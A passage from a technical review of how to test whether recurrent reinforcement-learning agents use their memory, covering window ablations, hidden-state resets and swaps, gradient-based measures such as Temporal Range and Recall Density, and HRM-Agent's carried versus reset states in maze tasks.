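| Copy-5 | 0.66 (m = 8) | 1.00 (m = 8) | 0.44 (m = 8) | 0.38 (m = 8) |
| Copy-10 | 0.87 (m = 16) | 0.23 (m = 16) | 0.90 (m = 16) | 1.00 (m = 16) |

At least one policy scores exactly 1.00 in every row, which suggests that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scaled the scores to the best rebuilt result on each task. If so, a score of 1.00 doesn't mean perfect play. This could explain the strangest entry, in which LEM does best on RepeatFirst with only the current observation, even though that observation normally doesn't include the value it has to repeat.

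It would also mean that these scores can't be compared directly with the returns the policies get when they carry their state as usual. Those returns ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 on CartPole, but from 0.41 to 0.53 on its noisy stateless version and from 0.41 to 0.52 on Copy-10. On RepeatFirst, the LSTM scored 1.00 and LEM scored 0.54.

The Copy tasks are the best evidence that the method works. To copy an observation from k steps ago, the agent needs a window of at least k + 1. In 12 of the 16 combinations of policy and Copy task, the best window was the shortest one tested that met this requirement, and in the other four it was longer.

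### Missing information or an unfamiliar state

On CartPole, the GRU and LSTM policies did best with the current observation alone, so the task evidently requires no memory. Yet LEM and LinOSS got lower returns when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues restricted them to that observation. The researchers think the likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the hidden states in the test and those in training. The network learned to act on states built up over many steps, and a state built from one observation may be unlike any of them.

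A simple recurrent unit shows how this can happen. Suppose that its update is

h_t = 0.9 × h_{t-1} + 0.1 × g(x_t),

where g(x_t) is a number computed from the observation. If the observation stays the same, h_t gradually approaches g(x_t). Starting from zero, it reaches 10% of that value after one step, 57% after eight and 90% after 22. All of the relevant information is present after the first step, but the signal is ten times weaker than the rest of the network expects. The agent may therefore need a long window even if the older observations tell it nothing new.

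The averages across all seven windows also suggest that something other than missing information affects the scores. LEM scored 1.00 on CartPole with m = 4 but averaged only 0.45. If it had kept its best score with every longer window, its average would have been at least 0.71, so some longer windows must have scored considerably lower. The LSTM did best with one observation and averaged 0.74. Since a longer window contains everything in a shorter one, missing information can't explain these results. The networks may perform badly with partly built states, or the code may handle the start of an episode differently from how it was handled in training, for example by filling the gaps in the window with zeros.

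Another warning sign is that the reset agent does worse than a well-trained memoryless one. If it does better, as the air-hockey agent did, the reset may still have disrupted it somewhat.

Rebuilding the state can also improve an agent's score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimated Temporal Range with small LEM policies, then trained larger ones that carried their state in the usual way. They tested the larger policies with states rebuilt from a window slightly longer than the estimate, and from one half as long:

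| Task | Carried state | Full window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 0.474 | 0.953 (m = 14) | 0.637 (m = 7) |
| Copy-3 | 0.934 | 0.970 (m = 14) | 0.838 (m = 7) |
| Copy-10 | 0.561 | 0.979 (m = 18) | 0.052 (m = 9) |

With the full window, the policies reached 201% of the carried-state score on Noisy Stateless CartPole and 174% on Copy-10. A state rebuilt from 14 or 18 observations is still a memory, so these scores don't show that the policies' memory was useless. On Copy-10, the score falls to 0.052 with a window of 9 because that window, unlike the window of 18, leaves out the observation that the agent has to copy. At most, the full-window results suggest that information from before the window hurts performance. That would fit the finding in the memoroids paper that recurrent Q-functions stayed sensitive to old, irrelevant observations.

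The difference in scores may instead come from how they were measured. The carried-state scores are the policies' final performance in training, while the rebuilt-state scores come from separate evaluations. PPO agents choose actions partly at random during training. If the evaluations used the most probable action instead, scores could have risen without any change to the memory. Evaluating the carried state under the same conditions as the rebuilt ones would settle this. So would extending the window to the whole episode, because the two kinds of state must then match.

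### Making the replacement more familiar

Investigators can reduce distribution shift in several ways, each with a drawback. The simplest is to replace the state with its average over many episodes, preferably at the same time-step. This keeps each unit near its usual value and preserves any constants that later layers rely on. But the average may not be a state that the network normally produces. For example, if a unit is at +1 after the cue "up" and −1 after "down", its average is 0, which never occurs after either cue.

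Drawing a state at random from another episode avoids this, because the network produced that state itself. But the state contains information about the wrong episode, which may be worse than no information. In a T-Maze with evenly split cues it is no worse, since the agent would be right half the time, the same as guessing. In a navigation task, though, an agent with a map of a different house might keep walking into walls when an agent with no map might explore. The borrowed state may also conflict with what the agent currently sees, which makes the combination unfamiliar to the network even though each part is normal.

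Another option is to start with the hidden state at zero and let the network process a few recent observations before it acts. This warm-up lets the state settle, but it also restores the information in those observations. The simple unit above needs 22 steps to get within 10% of its usual value, so a test with that much warm-up can detect only reliance on older information. In the air-hockey task, warming up the network on the visible part of the shot would restore everything the reset was supposed to remove.

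The problem also arises in training. Many agents learn from short sequences drawn from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, and a recurrent network needs a starting hidden state for each sequence. The algorithm can use zeros or the agent's own state, saved when the experience was collected. But the weights keep changing, so a saved state gradually becomes stale, and the updated network may interpret it differently. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect and developed a better training strategy. The resulting agent, R2D2, scored four times the previous best on a set of 57 Atari games.

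Later work handled the starting state in different ways. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports that saved states were no better than starting from zero with a warm-up, called a burn-in. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes an agent that used both a saved state and a burn-in. To limit the drift, it used a much longer burn-in and shorter training sequences than R2D2.

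Stale states are less of a problem for PPO because it discards its experience after each round of training, but the weights still change several times within a round. The blog post *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM* compares training with and without regular recalculation of the saved states. Recalculation made a large difference to rewards on a task where the agent had to find several goals and travel between them, but little difference on one where it could mostly head for a visible goal. A finished agent's saved states don't go stale because its weights no longer change, but moving a state between two versions of a network saved at different points in training would cause the same problem.

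Finally, the designers can reset the state at random moments during training, so that the agent gets used to resets. However, this produces a different agent, which may learn to store less, to go back and check cues, or to leave traces in its environment. Its behaviour after a reset is therefore weak evidence of how much the original agent relied on its memory.

Retraining the agent with its hidden state reset at every step is a better way to test whether carrying the state forward is useful, and Dang and Rawlinson trained HRM-Agent with and without the reset for this reason. But even if the retrained agent does as well as the original, the original may still depend on its carried state.

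### Swapping in a state from another episode

Resetting an agent's hidden state can show that the agent needs it, but swapping hidden states between agents can also show what they use them for. Suppose two agents with identical weights are at the junction of a T-Maze after seeing different signposts. If we swap their hidden states and each agent then turns the way the other should have, the states must contain the cue and the agents must be acting on it, because disruption alone would not reliably send both agents in the predicted direction.

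For the swap to work, the two episodes have to reach the same current observation but call for different actions. The investigator should check that all other inputs match too, including previous actions and any clock. As a control, the investigator should use the same procedure to put each agent's own state back, which should change nothing. A second control is to swap states between episodes that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the route taken to the same junction, which should leave the choice unchanged.

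Wijmans and colleagues ran an early version of this with their blind navigation agents. After one agent reached its goal, they gave its final hidden state to a second agent, which had trained with such inherited states and had to make the same journey. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0% on path efficiency, which is 100% if an agent always succeeds by the shortest route. The second agent often did better by cutting out the first agent's detours.

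The 22-point gap between the first agent and the second agents that inherited its state exaggerates the value of that state. Second agents that started from zeros still scored roughly 72%, well above the first agent, partly because second agents attempted only journeys that the first agent had completed. Second agents with an inherited state scored about 13 points more than those that started from zeros, and this difference is the better estimate of the state's value. States from an untrained network were no better than zeros, so the first agent must have learned to store the information that made its states useful.

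The second agent was trained with inherited states, which avoided the problem of distribution shift. But it may have learned to extract information from them that the first agent never used, so the transfer is evidence about what the state contains. The evidence that the first agent's success depended on observations from hundreds of steps earlier comes from the window ablation.

More recently, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, swapped memories without training the recipient. They tested two robot policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, which store past observations in a memory bank. In one task, the robot has to return a block to the tray it came from. Partway through ordinary episodes, they replaced the robot's history with one that indicated a different tray, and the robot went for that tray in all 48 trials with each policy. When they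 put back the robot's own history instead, it succeeded in 48 of 48 trials with one policy and 47 of 48 with the other. Clearing Mem-0's bank reduced its successes to 11 in 48, although the bank began refilling immediately.

They also used a stricter test in which two different histories led to exactly the same current input. On the block-returning task, swapping histories changed Mem-0's movements in all 64 pairs, and it chose the correct tray 73% of the time. It was right in both directions and with all three random seeds in only 20 pairs, which is far more than the one pair expected from coin flips but still not reliable. In another task, where the robot had to exchange two blocks, the history changed its movements in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray it chose. An investigator who measured only whether the actions changed would have counted this as memory use, even though the memory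 did not help the robot make the right choice.

Investigators can also restore a memory bank one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues cleared Mem-0's bank during the block-exchanging task, then put back a single 4,096-byte component. Success rose from 6 to 20 episodes out of 36, as high as when they rebuilt the whole bank. The undisturbed robot succeeded in 26. A recurrent network's hidden state has no such labelled parts, so to replace one fact without changing the rest, investigators must first find which units, or combinations of units, represent it.

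## Measuring sensitivity to earlier observations

A gradient measurement estimates how much an agent's output at one step would change if a single earlier observation had been slightly different. It can show which past steps affect the output, whereas resetting or swapping the hidden state changes all the information the agent carries from earlier steps at once. It also avoids putting the network into an unfamiliar state.

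Let y_s be the agent's output at step s, such as a score for each of c possible actions, and let x_t be an earlier observation consisting of d numbers. The derivative

J_{s,t} = ∂y_s/∂x_t

is a table with c rows and d columns, called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one action's score changes as one number in the observation changes. In a recurrent network, the chain rule splits it into

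J_{s,t} = (∂y_s/∂h_s) × (∂h_s/∂h_{s-1}) × … × (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) × (∂h_t/∂x_t).

Backpropagation computes this product from left to right, as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the last factor is a derivative with respect to the observation. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one action's score with respect to every earlier observation, so an agent with two actions needs two passes for each output step.

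The calculation holds all other observations fixed, so it measures only the influence that passes through the network. The feedforward agent that kept time by moving its gaze would show no sensitivity to earlier images, because its record of the past was in the current image.

Investigators can't compute gradients through every agent. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) proposes a method that needs only a record of the agent's behaviour. It estimates the mutual information between the agent's history and its current action, or how much knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the action. The result is a lower bound on the memory capacity the behaviour requires.

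### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarise the derivatives in a single number, Temporal Range. For a window of T steps, the procedure is:

1. Reduce each J_{s,t} to its size, ‖J_{s,t}‖. They usually take the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. For each observation, average these sizes over all later outputs in the window: w_t = (1/(T − t)) × Σ_{s=t+1}^{T} ‖J_{s,t}‖.
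3. Take the lag of each observation to be T − t, its distance from the end of the window, and average the lags with w_t as the weights: Temporal Range = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t.
4. Average over several episodes.

The result is a number of steps between 0 and T − 1. It stays the same if every output, or every input, is multiplied by a constant, but changing the units of only some inputs can alter it. For example, an agent might see a cue at the start of an episode and distances in metres after that. If the same agent received the distances in centimetres, the derivatives for the later observations would be a hundred times smaller, and the agent would seem to look further back.

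The formula comes from a set of axioms. Consider a linear function with one output at the end of the window, y_T = Σ_t B_t x_t, where each B_t is a matrix. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require a score to follow two rules:

- If the output depends only on the observation from k steps earlier, the score is k.
- If two functions L_1 and L_2 depend on different observations, the score of αL_1 + βL_2 is the average of their scores, weighted by |α| and |β|.

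Only one score satisfies both rules: Σ_t ‖B_t‖ (T − t) / Σ_t ‖B_t‖. The proof splits the function into one piece for each observation. The first rule gives the score of each piece, and the second gives its weight in the average. A similar set of rules, in which scores add instead of averaging, leads to the numerator alone.

The second rule also needs to require that L_1 and L_2 have the same size. Otherwise, doubling L_1 and halving α would change the combined function's score without changing the function.

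Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues apply the same formula to a neural network's derivatives, which describe the best linear approximation to the network around the observations it received. But the proof is for a linear function with one output, and a policy has an output at every step, so the uniqueness result doesn't justify step 2, which averages over outputs at different times.

A linear recurrent network shows what the weights look like when there is only one output. Its update and output are

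h_t = A h_{t-1} + C x_t and y_T = Q h_T,

so the derivative of the output with respect to x_t is Q A^{T−t} C. The influence of an observation thus depends on powers of A. If the hidden state is a single number and A is 0.9, an observation loses a tenth of its influence at each step, and the average lag over a long window is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 9 steps. With A = 0.5 it is 1 step, and with A = 0.99 it is 99. In a larger network, some combinations of units may fade much more slowly than others. One slow combination can raise the score considerably even if the information in it is useless to the agent.

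### Scores for trained policies

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured the Temporal Range of the LEM, GRU, LSTM and LinOSS policies that they also tested with window ablation. These are the average scores, in steps:

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
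| RepeatFirst | 17.8 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

The scores tend to rise when a task requires more memory. Hiding part of the observation in CartPole raises them for all four policies, though only slightly for LinOSS, and all four score higher on Copy-10 than on Copy-1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues interpret the scores as actual distances back in time. They conclude from scores of about 10 on CartPole that LEM and the LSTM "genuinely rely on longer history", even though the task hardly needs it.

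The Copy tasks can test that interpretation, since a policy that outputs the observation from k steps ago should score k. On Copy-1, every policy scores at least seven steps too high. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the overestimates for LEM and LinOSS to slowly fading parts of the hidden state. However, even a policy that copied perfectly and depended on nothing else would score too high under their definition.

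### What a perfect copier would score

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that Copy-k scores exactly k, but they assume that the policy produces its only output at the last step of the window. A trained policy produces an output at every step. The score for a perfect copier that also produces an output at every step can be calculated from the published definition.

With k = 1 and a window of 32 steps, the length in the study's settings, the output at step 2 copies the observation at step 1, so the true lag is 1. But the formula gives that observation a lag of 31, its distance from the end of the window. Its weight is 1/31, because only one of the 31 later outputs depends on it. Weight times lag is therefore 1, as it is for every observation up to step 31. The numerator is 31, the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31, or about 4.03, and the score is about 7.7.

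For any k, the same calculation gives

(T − k) / (H_{T−1} − H_{k−1}),

where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 = 0.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried a version in which w_t is the largest derivative instead of the mean. For a perfect copier, every observation that the policy copies within the window then has the same weight, and the score is the average of the lags from k to T − 1, or (T − 1 + k)/2. With T = 32, the two versions give:

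| Steps back (k) | Score with the mean | Score with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 20.5 |

The study's results with the maximum support this calculation. On Copy-1, the four policies score between 15.5 and 16.0, close to the predicted 16. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues noticed that scores with the maximum cluster between about 15 and 18, which they explained by the largest derivative tending to be similar across tasks. The calculation suggests that measuring lags from the end of the window could also explain the clustering, because it would keep the scores close together even if every policy copied perfectly.

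The calculation also changes the meaning of the calibration errors, the average differences between the measured scores and k:

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS | Perfect copier (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 9.65 | 7.40 | 11.29 | 10.11 | 6.7 |
| Copy-3 | 9.13 | 4.92 | 14.31 | 10.30 | 8.5 |
| Copy-5 | 10.14 | 5.45 | 12.25 | 9.69 | 8.9 |
| Copy-10 | 6.63 | 2.28 | 5.91 | 6.72 | 8.4 |

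A small error doesn't indicate accuracy here. The GRU has the smallest error on Copy-10, but a perfect copier's error would be more than three times as large. LEM's scores look better by this comparison, because all four are within three steps of a perfect copier's. We shouldn't expect an exact match, since none of the policies copied perfectly.

### Reading the CartPole scores again

LEM scores 9.9 on CartPole, as would a policy that responded only to the observation from two steps earlier. The score also fits a policy whose sensitivity falls by a third with each further step, giving an average true lag of three steps. The LSTM scores slightly lower, at 9.6, so neither score shows that the policy uses observations from ten steps back. With the maximum, all four policies score between 16.0 and 16.4 on CartPole, close to the 16 that a policy would get if it consistently responded more to the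 previous observation than to any older one.

A policy can score 7.7 even if it depends only slightly on the previous observation. The average in step 2 starts with the output one step after the observation, so it leaves out each output's sensitivity to the current observation. A policy that is 99 times as sensitive to the current observation as to the previous one, and ignores everything older, gets the same score as a policy that depends on the previous observation alone. Investigators also need to report sensitivity to the current observation, to show how much the past matters in comparison.

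The GRU's low scores are harder to explain. If a policy's sensitivity depends only on how old an observation is, its score is a weighted average of the scores for perfect copiers, so it can't be below 7.7. The GRU scored 1.9 on CartPole, 3.7 on RepeatFirst and 4.4 on Stateless CartPole. With the maximum instead of the mean, it scored 16.1 on CartPole, which suggests that its largest derivatives were spread across the whole window. This is evidence against the explanation that its sensitivity was much greater near the end of the window. If the largest derivatives were equally large throughout, the score with the mean could not be below about 6.1. The GRU's sensitivity may have been extremely uneven, the mean and maximum scores may come from different runs, or the code may not follow the published formula.

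Measuring each derivative's lag from the output it belongs to fixes the main problem:

Σ_{s,t} ‖J_{s,t}‖ (s − t) / Σ_{s,t} ‖J_{s,t}‖.

For a perfect copier, every nonzero derivative has s − t = k, so the score is k. This score is also closer to the measure that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues adapted, which comes from *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025). Bamberger and colleagues study networks whose inputs and outputs belong to the nodes of a graph. For each output, they average the distance between its node and each input's node, weighted by the derivatives, then average over outputs. If the nodes are time-steps, a copier scores k on this measure too.

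The corrected formula still favours short lags somewhat, because a window of 32 steps contains 31 pairs of steps that are one apart but only 22 that are ten apart. Averaging the derivatives at each lag before combining them removes this bias. Plotting the average for each lag is better than combining them, because a policy that uses the observation from one step back half the time and from 19 steps back the other half has an average lag of 10 but never uses an observation from ten steps back.

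Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues posted their paper in December 2025 and don't appear to have revised the definition since. Running their code on a hand-written copier would show whether the code uses the published formula. Until then, the scores are more useful for comparing tasks than for measuring distances. The evidence for how much history each policy needs comes from the window ablations.

### Sensitivity to observations that should not matter

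A fully visible task offers another check on gradient measures, because the current observation contains everything the agent needs. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* introduces ten simple video games, each with a fully visible version and one that hides part of the screen. The researchers trained seven kinds of memory network on these games, including a GRU and the LRU, a recurrent layer with a linear state update. They measured how sensitive each network's Q-function was to earlier images.

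They used two gradient tools. One maps the derivatives onto the pixels of each earlier image and shows which parts of it affect the current value estimate. The other, Recall Density, gives the share of the total sensitivity that belongs to each time-step. If n is the step at which the network estimates the values, the share of the image o_t is

δ(t) = Σ_a ‖∂Q_n(a)/∂o_t‖ / Σ_{i=0}^{n} Σ_a ‖∂Q_n(a)/∂o_i‖,

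where Q_n(a) is the estimated value of action a at step n, and the size of a derivative is the sum of its absolute values over all pixels. To combine episodes of different lengths, the researchers rescale time to run from 0 to 1 and average the shares. A second version of the formula uses the action probabilities instead of the Q-function.

Recall Density avoids both of the problems with Temporal Range described above by measuring sensitivity from a single output at the end of the episode and including the current image in the total. On the fully visible games, a substantial share of the sensitivity belonged to the first two-thirds of the episode for every network and every game, although nearly all of it could in principle have belonged to the current image. The networks could also have learned to ignore their memory, because they had a direct connection that bypassed it. The researchers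 call this pattern "value smearing". It persisted when they trained a network to predict only the next reward, and they found similar patterns with two other training algorithms, PPO and DQN.

Sensitivity to irrelevant history can be harmful. The researchers recorded episodes, added noise to a single image, and ran the network on the altered recording. In some cases the noise changed the agent's preferred action 50 or even 100 steps later. The paper calls this effect "recurrent state contamination", though an earlier version said that such observations "poison" the agent's memory. These examples show that the effect can occur, but they don't establish how often it does.

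Noise might also change the actions because the image-processing layers were never trained on anything like it. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the order of the first few images without altering the images themselves. The actions still changed, which must be due to memory, since the later images were the same as before. Shuffling also changed the actions of a transformer, which has no recurrent state.

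But some of this sensitivity might be useful, because an agent that reuses computation on a fully visible task also has to be sensitive to earlier observations. The researchers measure the effect of memory on such tasks with Memory Bias, the score of a network with memory minus that of a memoryless network. Its average over all the games is negative for every kind of memory, which they interpret as a disadvantage of having memory.

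For the LRU, that average depends on a single game. It scored about −0.98 on all three levels of fully visible Tetris, while the memoryless network scored −0.23, −0.21 and −0.57. On the other 27 combinations of game and level, the LRU scored about 0.02 more on average. These are the results on fully visible MineSweeper, where an agent has to work out the positions of hidden mines from the numbers on the board:

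| Level | LRU | GRU | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The recurrent networks might have done better on the hard level because they carried some of their deductions forward from step to step. But they may also be larger or easier to train, and MinGRU, a simplified GRU, scored only 0.16. Testing a network that resets its state at every step would help distinguish these explanations. Sensitivity to old images in a fully visible game does not by itself show that the agent is making a mistake.

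### Strong dependence with a small derivative

A gradient measure can be close to zero even for an observation that completely determines what the agent does, because derivatives describe the effect of very small changes and the changes that matter to an agent may be large. For example, a T-Maze cue x might be +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", and the network might store it as h = tanh(5x), which levels off near 1 and −1. Switching the cue from "up" to "down" changes h from nearly 1 to nearly −1 and sends the agent the other way, but the derivative of h at x = 1 is only about 0.0009 because the curve is almost flat there.

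This is a particular problem for memory, because a network that stores a cue reliably probably has some units in this flat range, where small disturbances have little effect. Normalising the scores doesn't help, because if the derivative for the cue is tiny, even slight sensitivity to recent, irrelevant observations can dominate the average.

Something like this may have happened on RepeatFirst. The LSTM achieved the highest possible normalised return on that task, so it must have remembered the first observation. If the window began at the start of the episode and the LSTM depended only on that observation, its Temporal Range would be 31. The measured value was 12.5, so either the window left out the first observation or most of the measured sensitivity was to other observations.

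Output probabilities can flatten out in the same way. When an agent gives an action a probability of 99.9%, changes in the scores from which the network calculates that probability barely affect it, so it is usually better to differentiate the scores. This doesn't help with flat ranges inside the network, but integrated gradients can, because they average the derivative along a path from one input to another. In the T-Maze example, the average between x = −1 and x = 1 is almost exactly 1, which correctly reflects the change in h. A simpler test is to replace the old cue with the other one, run the network through the rest of the recorded episode, and see whether the action changes. Unlike random noise, the other cue appeared in the network's training.

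### Large derivatives without useful memory

A large derivative can also be misleading, because it may reflect changes to an observation that never occur in the environment, or a slowly fading trace that affects the action scores without changing which action scores highest. Untrained recurrent networks are sensitive to past inputs too, so the sensitivity profile of an untrained network is a useful baseline.

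A study of training gradients also suggests caution about treating gradient size as a measure of importance. In *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, Li, Huang and Duan (2026) trained transformer policies to fly simulated quadrotors by differentiating through the simulator. They blocked some of the paths that carry gradients back through memory, but left the policy's use of its memory unchanged. When the policy's observations didn't include velocity, blocking all of these paths raised final tracking error by 34% on average. But the size of the gradients along each path didn't predict which path would raise the error more when blocked. These gradients are used to train the weights and don't measure what a finished policy is sensitive to, so the result is only indirect evidence about Temporal Range.

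For policies that can't be differentiated, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small LEM policy on the same task and measuring that instead. The result may be informative about the task, but it is weak evidence about the original policy, because the four types of network they tested on CartPole all balanced the pole well yet scored between 1.9 and 12.4.

### A remembered fact or a stored plan

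Gradient measures cannot distinguish reuse of information from reuse of computation. An agent that remembers the signpost in a T-Maze could have the same sensitivity profile as one that follows a stored route through a fully visible maze.

In the fully visible maze, the investigator can also add a wall to the first image only and check whether this changes the agent's action several steps later. If it does, the agent is relying on something it stored at the start, even though the current image shows the true maze. The stored information could be the route itself or a map that the agent searches again at every step.

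The absence of an effect is equally hard to interpret. A wall that isn't on the route may not change the plan. A very small change to the image may not change it either, because a route either passes through a square or doesn't. The derivative with respect to the first image could therefore be close to zero even if the agent follows a stored plan exactly. To find out whether the agent has such a plan, an investigator has to look for its contents in the hidden state.

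## Comparing carried and fresh starting states

An agent that has stored a plan should have less planning left to do at the next environment step than one that starts from nothing. If the agent takes several inner steps before each action, an investigator can test for this without knowing what the hidden state contains. The investigator tracks the hidden state across the inner steps and checks whether it gets close to its final value sooner from a carried start than from a fresh one.

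Dang and Rawlinson compared carried and fresh starting states in HRM-Agent in October 2025 and concluded that the agent reuses computation from earlier environment steps. Their measurements fit that conclusion, but an agent that does not reuse computation could produce the same curves.

### The inner loop

HRM-Agent adapts the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). HRM takes in a whole puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a 30-by-30 maze, and produces the whole solution. It has about 27 million weights and learns from puzzles with known solutions. Its hidden state has two parts, each with its own module:

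z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every inner step,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T inner steps.

Here x is the encoded puzzle, which stays fixed. In each cycle, the low-level module updates z_L while z_H stays fixed, then the high-level module uses the result to update z_H, which gives the low-level module a new context. After N cycles, an output layer produces the answer from z_H. Wang and colleagues found that the changes in z_L shrink within each cycle and jump when z_H changes, so a small change between inner steps doesn't mean that HRM has finished.

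These N × T inner steps make up a segment. HRM works on a puzzle for up to 16 segments, carrying both parts of the state from each segment to the next, and a small trained component determines when to stop. In training, gradients pass only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the loop ends at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

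HRM's two modules may matter less to its performance than the repetition. The similarly titled critique *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a single eight-layer module performs about as well as the two modules. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributes much of the performance to the outer loop of segments.

As Rodrigues and Kang explain in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM resets its state whenever the input changes. An agent's input changes at every environment step, so Dang and Rawlinson tried both keeping the state between steps and resetting it.

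### A maze agent with two kinds of start

HRM-Agent has only 541,186 weights. Its output layer estimates a Q-value for each of four directions. The agent is trained with Q-learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Dang and Rawlinson switched off adaptive stopping, so the agent takes the same number of inner steps before every move. Their settings list a maximum of eight recurrent steps.

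The "Carry Z" variant starts each episode from a random vector, and each later environment step from the final z_L and z_H of the previous step. The "Reset Z" variant starts every environment step from a random vector. It isn't clear whether this vector is new each time, as the method description suggests, or a "constant random vector", as stated in one caption. A network can adapt to a constant starting vector, but a new random one at every step might make learning harder.

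The agent can see the whole maze, including the goal and the current state of the doors. Dang and Rawlinson used two kinds of maze, both with random starting points and goals:

- In the four-rooms maze, a door stands in each of the four doorways between rooms. One door is always shut, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the environment picks the shut door afresh. The agent can always go round the other way.
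- The random maze has a grid of permanent walls, ten more walls that change place between episodes, and five doors that each have a 5% chance of opening or closing at every step. Shut doors can block every route for a while, so the agent may have to wait.

Each variant had five training runs. Both variants reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and their average episode length in both mazes was close to the theoretical optimum of roughly ten steps. In the random maze, the agent with a carried state learned faster in four of the five runs. If we treat the runs as five pairs and assume that carrying the state makes no difference, that agent would still learn faster in at least four pairs 19% of the time. Faster learning would also be weak evidence about the trained agent, especially if the reset agent had to cope with fresh noise at every step.

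### Distance to the last state

To study the loop, Dang and Rawlinson recorded z_L and z_H after each inner step and calculated the mean squared difference between each and its value at the last inner step before the move. They took the median over many environment steps, separating steps where a door had just changed from steps where none had. They reasoned that if the state contains the planned route, a carried state should start close to its final value, but less close after a door has changed.

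The results broadly agreed. In both mazes, the state after one inner step was closer to its final value with a carried start than with a reset. With a carried start, this distance was larger when a door had changed. In the random maze, the carried state also approached its final value faster, whether or not a door had changed. In the four-rooms maze, the distance for z_H did not fall steadily and peaked at the fourth inner step.

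Dang and Rawlinson also plotted how far the state at each inner step was from the state after the first inner step. The state moved less with a carried start, which they interpret as a sign of more consistent plans. But the two plots are not independent evidence, because the last point on this plot and the first point on the other are both the distance between the first and last states.

The agent didn't save any computation in these experiments, because both variants took the same number of inner steps and did about equally well. At most, the curves suggest that a carried state would let the agent stop earlier.

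They are weak evidence even for that, because a carried state would probably start close to its final value whatever it contained. The agent moves one square between environment steps and perhaps a door changes, so a loop that ends in similar states for similar observations will end near where it ended last time. But a random vector is unlike anything the loop produces. Dang and Rawlinson suggest that the state contains all or part of the route, but they didn't try to decode a route from it.

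The effect of door changes doesn't settle the matter either. In the random maze, at least one door changes on about 23% of steps, and many of these changes are irrelevant to the agent's route. In the four-rooms maze, when an agent has one doorway left to cross, a newly shut door is the one it needs only a third of the time, if each open door is equally likely to shut next. Dang and Rawlinson acknowledge that irrelevant changes dilute the effect. Taking the median makes this worse, because if fewer than half of the changes matter and those produce the largest distances, the median comes from a change that doesn't matter. The larger distance may therefore show only that the state reflects which doors are open, which would also be true if the agent stored a map and searched it again at every step.

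### Does normalisation make the distances comparable?

The curves for carried and reset states come from separately trained networks. If one network simply used smaller numbers than the other, all its distances would be smaller too.

HRM's design rules this out. Each module ends by dividing the vector at every position by its root mean square, so that the squares of its d numbers average 1. Many networks then multiply the result by learned scales, but Wang and colleagues leave these out. For two vectors a and b normalised in this way,

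(1/d) × Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. HRM-Agent probably works the same way, since Dang and Rawlinson describe it as the simplest possible adaptation of HRM. If so, neither variant can have shorter distances just because its numbers are smaller.

But one network may use a narrower range of directions than the other. Suppose nine-tenths of the squared length of every state in one network comes from a pattern shared by all mazes, and the rest is unrelated from maze to maze. The states for two unrelated mazes then have a cosine of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2. In a network without the shared pattern, the distance would be 2. The first network's states would seem ten times as consistent even if neither network reused anything. Dividing each curve by the typical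 distance between final states for unrelated mazes in the same network would correct for this.

### A fast loop and a sluggish one

Two simple loops show why distances can be misleading even within a single network. The first loop halves its distance to the right answer at every pass, so it takes four passes to get from a distance of 16 to a distance of 1. A carried state that starts at 1 therefore saves four passes over a fresh state that starts at 16, however close the loop has to get. In general, starting this loop at distance d instead of D saves log₂(D/d) passes.

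The agent benefits from a carried state only if the loop can stop early. After eight passes, the remaining distance is 1/16 with a fresh start and 1/256 with a carried one. If any distance below 0.1 gives the right move, the agent makes the same move after the same amount of work in both cases. This may be true of HRM-Agent.

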